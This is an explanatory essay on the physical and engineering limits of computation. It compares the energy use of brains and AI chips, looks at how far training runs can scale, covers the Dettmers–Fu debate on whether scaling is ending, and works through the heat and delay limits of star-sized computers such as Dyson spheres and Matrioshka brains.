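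Cannell next estimates the power needed for the brain's wiring. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron. He assumes that a bit uses the energy of one switching operation to cross each tile. Sending a bit one millimetre then takes about 10⁻¹³ joules, close to the figure for real chips. For the brain's billion metres of fibre, at 10 bits per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.

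DaemonicSigil replies that moving a bit does not erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Wires on chips do have resistance, but Cannell's figure is not a minimum even for them. A typical wire loses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre when it charges to 1 volt and discharges. At 10 millivolts it would lose a ten-thousandth of that, and the signal on a one-millimetre wire would still be about 70 times as strong as the thermal noise. Designers use higher voltages because transistors need them to switch cleanly and quickly. Cannell accepts that light or superconductors could carry signals with far less loss, but considers optical links too bulky for short connections and superconductors impractical. Both are engineering judgements that future inventions may prove wrong.

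Axons are also much more complicated than wires. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Wolpert, a physicist, expects the machinery that moves a single bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Riedel, also a physicist, says that even the nerves that signal a leg to kick use far more energy than the message requires. Cells assemble proteins more efficiently, at about ten times the Landauer limit, according to a 2017 estimate by Wolpert and colleagues.

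Cannell's last argument treats a high-precision synaptic event as the multiplication of two 8-bit numbers, which the synapse carries out by averaging over about 100,000 noisy charge carriers. DaemonicSigil estimates that this takes about 6,000 electronvolts. But physics does not require a multiplier to work by averaging. A digital multiplier that discarded both inputs would lose at most 16 bits, so the minimum energy it needs is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell replies that a real digital multiplier needs many transistors and wires, which is again a point about engineering.

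None of these energy requirements is a thermodynamic minimum. In the discussion that followed, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation". That narrower claim is defensible, though even his figures for wiring and synapses add up to only 0.2 to 2 watts, against the 10 watts he assumes for the brain's computation. He also points out that a brain a million times as efficient would have less than 1 electronvolt for each synaptic event, too little for a reliable conventional device. But the exact figure, 0.6 electronvolts, is still about twice DaemonicSigil's minimum for a full multiplication. Thermodynamics therefore allows the improvement Yudkowsky had in mind, but this does not show that anyone can build such a machine.

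### Would a superintelligence need too much power?

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argues that computers are so much less efficient than brains that a superintelligence is highly unlikely with present technology. Its evidence comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and the computer needed more than eight hours for each second of brain activity. At that rate, simulating a human brain would take 2.7 gigawatts, and doing so in real time would take about 30,000 times more power.

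They put their estimate into an equation:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the brain's power, 12 watts in their calculation. f is how many times less efficient computers are than the brain, which they put at 2.7 × 10¹³. G is the number of people the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They set s to 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Surpassing one person would then take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing all eight billion people together would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or 2 per cent of the Sun's output.

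The paper divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 9 × 10⁸, but the correct result is 2.25 × 10⁸, so its value for f is four times too high. After correction, the estimated power needed for a machine that surpassed one person is still about 200 times American capacity.

A more serious problem is that an AI need not simulate neurons. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) argues that a newly designed AI's energy needs may have little to do with those of a simulated brain, because the AI could work directly with higher-level representations. For example, someone who multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper might take five minutes, during which the brain uses about 6,000 joules. Simulating that brain by the Blue Brain method would take 2 × 10¹⁶ joules, while a pocket calculator does the multiplication with a tiny fraction of a joule.

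Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation. They say a less detailed imitation might reduce the requirement by a factor of a thousand. They give no independent evidence that matching human abilities requires everything that happens inside neurons. Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Cannell says a single high-end graphics chip can perform. About a hundred such chips would hold the 10 terabytes that Cannell estimates for the brain's memory, and they would draw tens of kilowatts. With suitable software, such a machine would need about a billion times less power than the simulation. Stiefel and Coggan's paper is therefore good evidence that detailed brain simulation is an impractical route to superintelligence, but it provides little evidence about other routes.

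### The processing power of all life

Lloyd and Reilly count "bio-ops", a broader category than thought. A bio-op is a molecular change with a biological function, usually the making or breaking of a chemical bond. Photosynthesis captures about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight, and a bond involves roughly 0.1 to a few electronvolts. Dividing the power by the bond energy gives 10³³ to 10³⁵ bio-ops per second for all life on Earth, or 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² over four billion years. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could do as many operations in 0.2 to 20 seconds.

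Lloyd and Reilly also estimate that one human body performs 10²⁰ to 10²² bio-ops per second, about as many operations as all the world's computers. But they start from 1 to 10 per cent of 100 watts, at 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per bio-op, which gives only 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰. Their comparison also counts smaller steps in the body than in the computer. They credit each processor with 10 to 100 billion logical operations per second, yet elsewhere define a logical operation as the switching of one transistor. By Cannell's figures, a modern graphics chip has nearly 100 billion transistors, and about half of them switch a billion times per second. That makes 5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second, roughly the rate of bio-ops in one body.

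Most bio-ops keep cells alive and happen in plants as well as in people. Their total measures how much chemistry living things do, which is at best indirectly related to intelligence.

### Measuring intelligence in bits per joule

Some researchers have tried to bound intelligence itself. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a system on a list of tasks, with a weight for each, and divides the power it uses by its total score I. The proof of a minimum has two steps. A system that performs N irreversible bit operations must release at least N times the Landauer limit as heat. Perrier then assumes that

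I ≤ αN

where α is a constant that represents how much intelligence each irreversible operation yields. It follows that a higher score needs more energy.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning merges possible histories and overwrites memories, which a system cannot undo without expending energy. But a reversible machine like Bennett's avoids most of these losses, so N need not grow with the amount of thinking. The theory also gives no value or upper limit for α, and Perrier admits that it is unclear how far the link between irreversibility and intelligence holds. The score is unsuited to judging whether intelligence could be unlimited, because a system reaches the maximum once it completes every task on a finite list.

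*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) examines how much a system gains from built-in knowledge of a type of problem. In this theory, each bit of relevant structure in the hardware can at most double the speed, so ten bits allow a speed-up of up to about a thousand times. A table of memorised answers doesn't count as relevant structure, because it doesn't help with new cases. The proof assumes that the system solves problems by searching through possible programs, and that the search effort doubles with each extra bit of program length. Storing the structure also takes energy, so the system must use it often enough to save energy overall. At the Landauer limit, though, ten bits require only 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is negligible for any real machine.

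In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) measure the energy efficiency of learning and control separately. Learning efficiency is the number of new bits about its environment that an agent stores per joule, and control efficiency is the number of bits its actions can convey to its later observations per joule. For learning, they derive a maximum of one bit per kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature.

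This maximum holds only if the agent reuses its memory, returns to the same statistical state after each round, and the total includes the energy used to prepare any blank memory it receives. Takahashi and Hayashi show why with a counterexample in which an agent receives n blank bits and copies n unknown bits from its environment into them by reversible steps. If it works slowly enough, it learns all n bits while releasing almost no heat. But preparing the blank memory took energy, and counting that energy restores the limit.

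Takahashi and Hayashi also compare two language models, with about 410 million and one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger model compresses a billion tokens, or fragments of text, into 4.5 × 10⁸ fewer bits than the smaller one, but took about 4.4 × 10⁹ more joules to train. That is a gain of 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the maximum. However, the choice of a billion tokens is arbitrary, and testing the same models on ten times as much text would give ten times the efficiency. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that the result depends on such conventions and recommend using it only to compare systems under the same rules.

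*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) instead defines intelligence as the useful work an agent brings about divided by the information it irreversibly processes. Flipping one bit can start a large machine, so an agent can score highly by controlling powerful equipment, even if it has little to work out. The same agent could therefore count as more intelligent if it were given a bigger machine.

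## AI chips and how much further they can improve

A 2026-generation AI chip uses about 10⁻¹³ joules for each low-precision multiplication or addition, which is within the range of estimates for the energy used by a synaptic event in the brain. The Landauer limit would allow several million times as many operations for the same energy. Conventional chips will probably stop improving long before they reach that limit, and some researchers think improvement has nearly stopped already.

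### Why moving data takes most of the energy

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology in which transistors act as switches and metal wires carry signals between them. Transistors and wires both hold electric charge, and charging them uses energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects rough energy figures for the basic steps.

| Step | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
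|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One operation on 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
| Moving one bit across the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a 16-bit number takes about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, more than 500 times the energy of the operation that uses the number.

Miniaturisation helped transistors much more than wires. As manufacturers shrank transistors, the energy per switch fell with the square of their size. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its length, the square of the voltage, and its capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt). Making a wire thinner hardly changes its capacitance per metre, which stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. Chips also gained more wire, and a modern chip contains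 kilometres of it. Nir Magen and colleagues found in 2004 that wires already used about half of a processor's switching power. Ho and colleagues think wires now use most of it.

Transistors leak a little current even when idle, and in the early 2000s the industry forecast that this leakage would overtake all other power losses by the end of the decade. A chip with 80 billion transistors of the older flat type could leak about 520 watts. Manufacturers then switched to transistors with a raised fin, which by Ho and colleagues' figures would cut the chip's leakage to about a hundredth of a watt.

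Data movement limits speed as well as efficiency. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates this limit for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. The H100 can multiply and add 10¹⁵ pairs of 8-bit numbers per second, but can read or write only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes of main memory per second. To compute at full speed, it has to use each byte about 300 times.

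A chip running a language model can use each number many times because most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ steps but moves only 3n² numbers, so the chip uses each number n/3 times on average. The H100 therefore needs tables about 900 numbers wide to stay busy, and with smaller ones it spends part of its time waiting for data. For Rubin, the generation Nvidia began shipping in 2026, the published speeds imply that the chip must use each byte about 400 times. Memory has become much faster since the H100, but arithmetic has sped up more.

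### The distance to the Landauer limit

One joule is enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. To convert this into operations, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, consider what a chip loses when it combines two 8-bit numbers into one. It loses 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate results, which they round to 10. The limit is then

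3.5 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

By one estimate, the chips of early 2025 perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. This assumes ten erasures per operation, which is a rough guess, but if the right number were 5 or 20, the gap would change only by a factor of two.

The figure for existing chips depends on numerical precision, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The figures below use Nvidia's published peak rates for 8-bit numbers.

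| Chip | Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule | Factor below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 2.9 × 10¹² | 12 million |
| B200 (2024) | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 4.5 × 10¹² | 8 million |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | about 2,000 W | 9 × 10¹² | 4 million |

The power figure for Rubin comes from press reports, which range from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 10¹³ was too high for 8-bit numbers when they wrote, but it is about right for 2026, when the gap to the limit is 6.6 orders of magnitude. The gap is wider in use because a chip still draws power while waiting for data. A reversible chip could in principle go beyond the limit.

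### The best a conventional chip could do

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient CMOS itself could become. They assumed 4-bit numbers, a temperature close to today's, and circuits that throw away the energy of every signal. They also assumed that each transistor that switches has to charge one wire. The energy per operation is then

E = N × (Q + C × L × V²)

where N is the number of transistors that switch, Q the energy of one switch, C the wire's capacitance per metre, L its length and V the voltage. They gave each quantity a range.

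| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The best case for N assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, with a tenth of them active at a time. Real chips need many more for control. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, although many of them serve other purposes. The lower limit on voltage is also a matter of judgement. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" and "off" currents would then be so similar that correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving.

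Drawing random values from these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. The work needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

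The paper's printed range for losses in wires mistakenly uses the voltage where its own formula has the voltage squared. Correcting this raises the middle of the range about fourfold. Even if the same mistake affected the final estimate, the change would stay within the stated uncertainty.

A chip at this limit would still use about 15,000 times the energy that the Landauer limit requires, assuming a 4-bit operation erases about five bits. At mid-range estimates, each switch releases 60 times the minimum heat for erasing a bit, because a reliable switch needs a higher energy barrier. An operation also takes 300 switches instead of five erasures, which adds another factor of 60. The wires account for most of the remaining factor of four.

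The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take about 21 years, until the early 2040s. Buyers spend far more on the chip than on its electricity. In 2023 an H100 sold for around $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. But if chips became very cheap, the price of electricity would limit how far the price of computing could fall.

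The 200-fold figure is a limit of technology. Ho and colleagues left out chips that compute inside their memory, send signals as light or recover the energy of each signal. These designs would target the largest energy losses, so the figure is better evidence about how much ordinary chips can improve over the next two decades than about what physics allows.

### How large a training run can get

Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it predicts text better. They measure the size of a training run by the total number of operations. Adding chips allows a larger run in the same time, but only if the chips can share the work.

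Erdil, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far such sharing can go. Developers can give each chip different text, different layers of the model, a slice of each matrix, or one of the model's "experts" (parts that each handle only some of the text). With all of these methods, the pieces get smaller as the number of chips grows, so each chip reuses its data less and exchanges more data with other chips per operation.

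Some of the work also has to happen in order. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Developers can take fewer steps by using more text in each one, but beyond an amount called the critical batch size, extra text hardly improves the step.

These sequential steps put an upper limit on the size of a run, however many chips it uses. Suppose a model has 100 layers with two matrix multiplications each. One training step goes through the layers forwards and then backwards, which makes 400 multiplications in sequence. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the delay in the network, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months allow about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can read 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By a common rule of thumb, the best number of parameters is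 a twentieth of that, or 4.4 × 10¹⁴. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is

6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ operations

Moving data becomes a problem much earlier. In the model, H100s start to lose a substantial part of their speed at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run of 2024. Training runs were then growing 4.2-fold per year. At that rate, they would reach this size in about three years and the absolute limit in about seven.

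Better networks would help, but mainly if they had both shorter delays and faster connections. Cutting all delays tenfold would move the point where H100s lose speed to 10²⁹ operations. Connecting every chip as fast as the eight inside one server would move it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both would move it to 5 × 10³¹. Nvidia's newer systems connect 72 chips at the higher speed, but they do much less to reduce delays. The speed of light will eventually limit how far delays can be cut, because in 0.9 microseconds, a tenth of the assumed delay, light travels only 270 metres, less than the length of a large data centre.

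Changes to the training method could matter far more. The maximum size of a training run grows with the square of the batch size and falls with the square of the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful batch size grows slowly as models improve, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has reported much faster growth. If this faster growth holds at larger scales, H100s could efficiently handle training runs of up to about 3 × 10³³ operations. The maximum also grows with the square of the training time, so a year allows a run 16 times as large as three months does.

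Money might run out before these limits apply. At September 2024 rental prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars. The model assumes that chips never fail, which makes its results somewhat optimistic. It explains well why adding chips to today's methods eventually stops working, but it doesn't rule out a method with fewer sequential steps.

### Dettmers's case that scaling is nearly over

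Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, drew a much stronger conclusion in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Dettmers also requires it to do physical work. He expects robots to take over only some of that work, because the data for training them is too expensive. He does consider AI useful. A month later he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 per cent of all code and text, and that an AI model had written over 95 per cent of the essay from his dictation.

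Dettmers argues that useful computing has to move distant pieces of information together before combining them, and that smaller transistors make the combining efficient but the moving relatively more demanding. Memory already takes up most of a chip's area. He says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, which is only partly right. Ho and colleagues' formula shows energy growing in proportion to distance. The delay along a bare wire does grow with the square, but designers avoid this by adding amplifiers along the way. Dettmers also considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, close to the best that physics allows. He gives an argument for why it is efficient but does not calculate how close it is to the optimum.

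He then argues that graphics chips have used up their easy gains. He says performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later improvements came from changes that manufacturers could make only once. They shortened numbers from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, and added circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory and better ways of loading data. Going much below 4 bits loses more than it saves. He expected the gains from arranging whole racks of chips better to run out in 2026 or 2027.

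Third, Dettmers argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. New ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, so each adds less, and physical resources get harder to bring together as their quantity grows. He doesn't name the studies he says support this, but published scaling laws for language models show a similar pattern, in which each further reduction in a model's error takes a multiple of the previous computing power. He says exponential improvement in chips used to keep the cost of steady progress roughly linear. Without better chips, the cost grows exponentially, and he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He thinks a superintelligent designer would not change this because it would face the same diminishing returns.

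Dettmers's argument is weakest in its claim that better chips used to offset the cost of scaling. Energy efficiency grew about 1.3-fold per year, doubling every 2.7 years, while training compute grew 4.2-fold per year. Lower-precision numbers and longer training runs made up part of the difference, but much of it came from buying more chips. Developers were therefore already paying exponentially growing costs. Money is a serious constraint, but scaling depended less on rapid improvements in chips than Dettmers suggests.

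### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered the same month with an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He also leads the team at the company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and finished models often use less than 10 per cent when answering questions. Fu also points out that existing models were trained on older hardware, so they do not yet show the effect of the newest clusters, which have 100,000 or more chips.

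Raising utilization from 20 to 100 per cent would give a fivefold gain, equal to about 13 months of progress at 4.2-fold growth per year. Training with 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers might double that to tenfold, or about 19 months. Taken alone, Fu's figures for training are therefore compatible with Dettmers's estimate of one or two more years. For progress beyond that, Fu has to rely on new chips, bigger clusters and better methods.

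The low figures for answering questions are partly due to data movement. An H100 generating text for one user reads each 8-bit parameter from memory and uses it once, but it would need to use it 300 times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. It can therefore use only about a third of 1 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. Serving 30 users together raises this to 10 per cent. Better software can improve how users are grouped, but it cannot simply switch on the idle circuits.

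A larger gain would have to come from designing models and chips for each other. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who runs a chip research firm, argues that separate twofold gains in the model, the kernels and the chip can multiply into a hundredfold gain. He notes that DeepSeek sized its model's experts to suit a particular generation of Nvidia chips. A hundredfold gain would take between six and seven independent doublings, and Dettmers's objection is that improvements in a mature field are seldom independent.

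Dettmers and Fu later debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), but agreed on much. Both judge AI's value by how widely people can use it, and both already rely on AI agents. Fu reported that agents can now help write kernels, which he considers some of the hardest code to write. If so, AI may speed up the software improvements he is counting on.

### The record since

Dettmers wrote that the last generation of significant chip improvements had essentially arrived. Judging by the figures for 8-bit numbers, Rubin does about twice as many operations per joule as the B200 and about three times as many as the H100. That is a doubling roughly every two and a half years, in line with the long-term trend, so his claim looks wrong for energy efficiency at low precision.

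Dettmers has a better case at 16 bits. Nvidia lists about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for Rubin, which at 2,000 watts is only about 40 per cent more per joule than the H100. Most of the progress has thus come from building chips around shorter numbers, and numbers can't be shortened indefinitely. His original claim was also about performance for the money, which can't be judged from peak speeds alone. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) compared earlier generations on running costs and reliability as well as speed, and warned that the comparison was less simple than Nvidia suggested.

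AI capabilities have not levelled off, though Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini model of late 2025 might mark a plateau. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch reports since September 2024.

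This is evidence against a plateau in 2026, but not against the rule that steady progress takes exponential resources. Under that rule, an index would rise by a constant amount each year while computing power multiplies. The index also cannot confirm Fu's explanation, because it does not separate the effect of new chips from that of better training methods, and the leading companies seldom publish how well they use their hardware. Dettmers's forecast for the end of scaling extends to December 2027, about when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected data movement to start slowing the largest training runs.

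## A star-powered computer and whether it could be a single mind

Once a chip does as much computation per joule as its design allows, computing more takes more energy. The largest nearby source is the Sun, which gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times the power humanity uses. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could eventually surround its star with collectors and use nearly all of its light. Astronomers call this a Dyson sphere, although a solid shell would be unstable and a real one would probably be a swarm of satellites. Nobody is close to building one. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that people have put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, enough to catch roughly 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

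A computer on this scale has to get rid of its heat, which is easier if it is large and cold, but a larger size makes it harder for its parts to communicate.

### Designs for very large computers

Sandberg ends his 1999 review with sketches of three such machines. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like carbon 9,000 kilometres in radius, close to the largest size at which diamond could withstand the pressure at the centre. It computes reversibly, stays at 4 kelvin and radiates 10¹⁰ watts, about as much as ten large power stations produce. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second.

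Its processors are a third of a millimetre across, so that light can cross one in a single step of a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). Each has about 100 links to others, and only one link in a hundred goes far. Even so, the long links take up 2,200 times as much room as the processors, which end up as a skin 1,350 metres thick around a ball of cabling, rather like the cortex of a brain. (Sandberg gives the number of processors as 5 × 10³⁷, but that many would fill over 400,000 planets of this size. His own dimensions imply about 5 × 10²⁸.)

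Uranos is a swarm of collectors and computers that orbit the Sun at the Earth's distance, at 395 kelvin. Sandberg assumes that it converts 30 per cent of the sunlight into usable power. That gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ watts, which is four times the figure he prints and enough for about 3 × 10⁴⁶ bit erasures per second. The third machine, Chronos, packs the mass of 250,000 Suns into a ball of quark matter 100 kilometres in radius. Sandberg hoped that rotation would hold it up, but that mass would form a black hole even at a radius of 740,000 kilometres, so Chronos is not a serious candidate.

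The futurist Robert Bradbury considered planet-sized computers obsolete. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), a mailing-list post, he proposed the Matrioshka brain, a set of shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. The innermost shell would run on starlight, and each outer shell would run on the waste heat of the one inside it. He expected a single shell to use about 30 per cent of the star's energy and a full nest 80 to 90 per cent. Most messages would travel inwards, where distances are short, while heat would travel outwards. His longer paper, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), also allows for versions built away from any star.

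### Heat and surface area

A computer produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it to space only through its surface. If a ball of radius r produces P watts per cubic metre, each square metre of its surface has to radiate rP/3 watts. A surface at temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the two equal gives the largest possible radius:

r = 3σT⁴/P

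Sandberg takes 1,000 kelvin as roughly the highest temperature molecular machinery could withstand, which gives a maximum radius of 170 kilometres for a ball that uses 1 watt per cubic metre. The human brain uses about 14,000 watts per cubic metre, and a ball using power at that density could have a radius of only 12 metres.

The machine could pump coolant from its interior to large radiators, but pumping takes power too. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), Bradbury guessed that a one-cubic-centimetre computer drawing 100,000 watts would need tens of per cent of its power for pumping, and a planet-sized one more than 99.999 per cent. He relied partly on second-hand remarks by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, so these numbers are rough. Cooling is still a real problem, though. A computer the size of Jupiter that used the Sun's whole output would have a surface at about 18,000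 kelvin, three times as hot as the Sun's.

Reversible computing reduces the heat, but the machine still has to erase the traces of its errors. Sandberg noticed that heat causes errors and correcting them releases more heat, which can cause further errors. A large machine that stores its bits in molecular bonds might therefore have two stable states, a cold one with few errors and one above about 2,400 kelvin in which it spends much of its energy correcting errors.

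### The same star at two temperatures

Heat removal favours spreading the machine thinly around the star. Suppose its outer surface is at 300 kelvin, where erasing a bit takes 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's output then pays for

3.83 × 10²⁶ / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second

At this temperature, a square metre radiates 459 watts. To get rid of the Sun's whole output, the shell needs a radius of

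R = √(3.83 × 10²⁶ / (4π × 459)) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres

which is 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Light takes 29 minutes to cross from one side to the other.

At 30 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a tenth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, so the same star can power ten times as many erasures. But each square metre of the shell radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the shell needs 10,000 times the area, and therefore 100 times the radius.

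| | 300 K | 30 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasures per second | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | 1.7 | 172 |
| Time for light to cross | 29 minutes | 2 days |
| Erasures while light crosses | 2.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁵³ |

The amount of computing grows with the square root of the radius, while the delay grows in proportion to the radius. Enlarging the machine therefore makes it more efficient but less able to work as a single mind.

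Wright has a more exact formula. Thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than the simple calculation assumes, but sunlight also brings some entropy in, which the shell has to pass on. If L is the star's output and T* its surface temperature, about 5,800 kelvin for the Sun, the rate is

r = (4/3) × (L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

For the shell at 300 kelvin, this gives 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second, so the simple estimate is good enough.

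Builders would be likely to run out of material long before they ran out of colder places to put it. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth. Sandberg counts about 28 Earth masses in the solar system outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium. All of it, spread over the shell at 30 kelvin, would make a layer about a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Doubling the mass of a shell adds only about 20 per cent to its computing, so Wright expects builders to prefer small, hot spheres. Builders with little material would do best to put it as close to the star as it could survive.

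Someone who cared only about total computation would still build farther from the star. Wright's earlier paper, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), puts the maximum for the Sun at about 10⁴⁹ operations per second, for a very large shell nearly as cold as space. Sandberg's best shell is at 6 kelvin, and light would take 52 days to cross it. (He gives its rate as 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures per second, but his formula yields about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸.) *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) suggests that a civilisation seeking the most computation from a galaxy's starlight would probably collect the light with something like dust. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so the parts of such a computer could hardly share a thought.

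### Whether nesting the shells helps

Wright's formula also counts against Bradbury's nested design. Suppose an inner shell at 300 kelvin surrounds the Sun, and an outer shell at 30 kelvin runs on its waste heat. The inner shell's rate is proportional to 1/300 − 1/5,800, and the outer shell's to 1/30 − 1/300. When the two are added, the 1/300 terms cancel and leave 1/30 − 1/5,800, which is what the outer shell could have achieved alone. The inner shell therefore adds nothing, and it lowers the total if the engines that extract the energy are less than ideal.

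This holds only for computers at the Landauer limit. A computer that uses far more energy than the limit may need the same energy per operation at any temperature, in which case reusing the energy allows more computation. Wright calculates that five nested shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin could together do 3.56 times as much work as the star's output, because each reuses the energy released by the last. Existing chips use millions of times more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, so Bradbury's design could make sense for a very long time.

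Wright's proof also counts only erasures and leaves out delay. A shell at 1,000 kelvin inside one at 30 kelvin would do 2.5 per cent of the computing. But light would cross the inner shell in 2.6 minutes, compared with two days for the outer one, so the inner shell could make joint decisions a thousand times as often. That advantage alone might make a nest of shells worth building.

### How long the far side takes to answer

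Scharf and Witkowski mention signal delay as one handicap of a brain built around a star, compared with a human brain, whose parts are close together but short of energy. How much the delay matters depends on how many steps each part takes while a signal crosses the whole brain. The comparison below assumes that neurons take a millisecond per step and machines a nanosecond, and that signals in the machines travel at the speed of light. The last column gives the time a neuron would need for the same number of steps.

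| System | Width | Time to cross | Steps meanwhile | At a neuron's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 1 ms | 1 | 1 ms |
| Data centre | 500 m | 1.7 µs | 1,700 | 1.7 seconds |
| Zeus | 18,000 km | 0.06 s | 60 million | 17 hours |
| Shell at 300 K | 5.2 × 10¹¹ m | 29 minutes | 1.7 trillion | 54 years |
| Shell at 30 K | 5.2 × 10¹³ m | 2 days | 170 trillion | 5,400 years |

These figures are for one-way messages. Sending a message and getting a reply takes twice as long. With the picosecond steps Sandberg chose for Zeus and Uranos, the step counts would be a thousand times higher.

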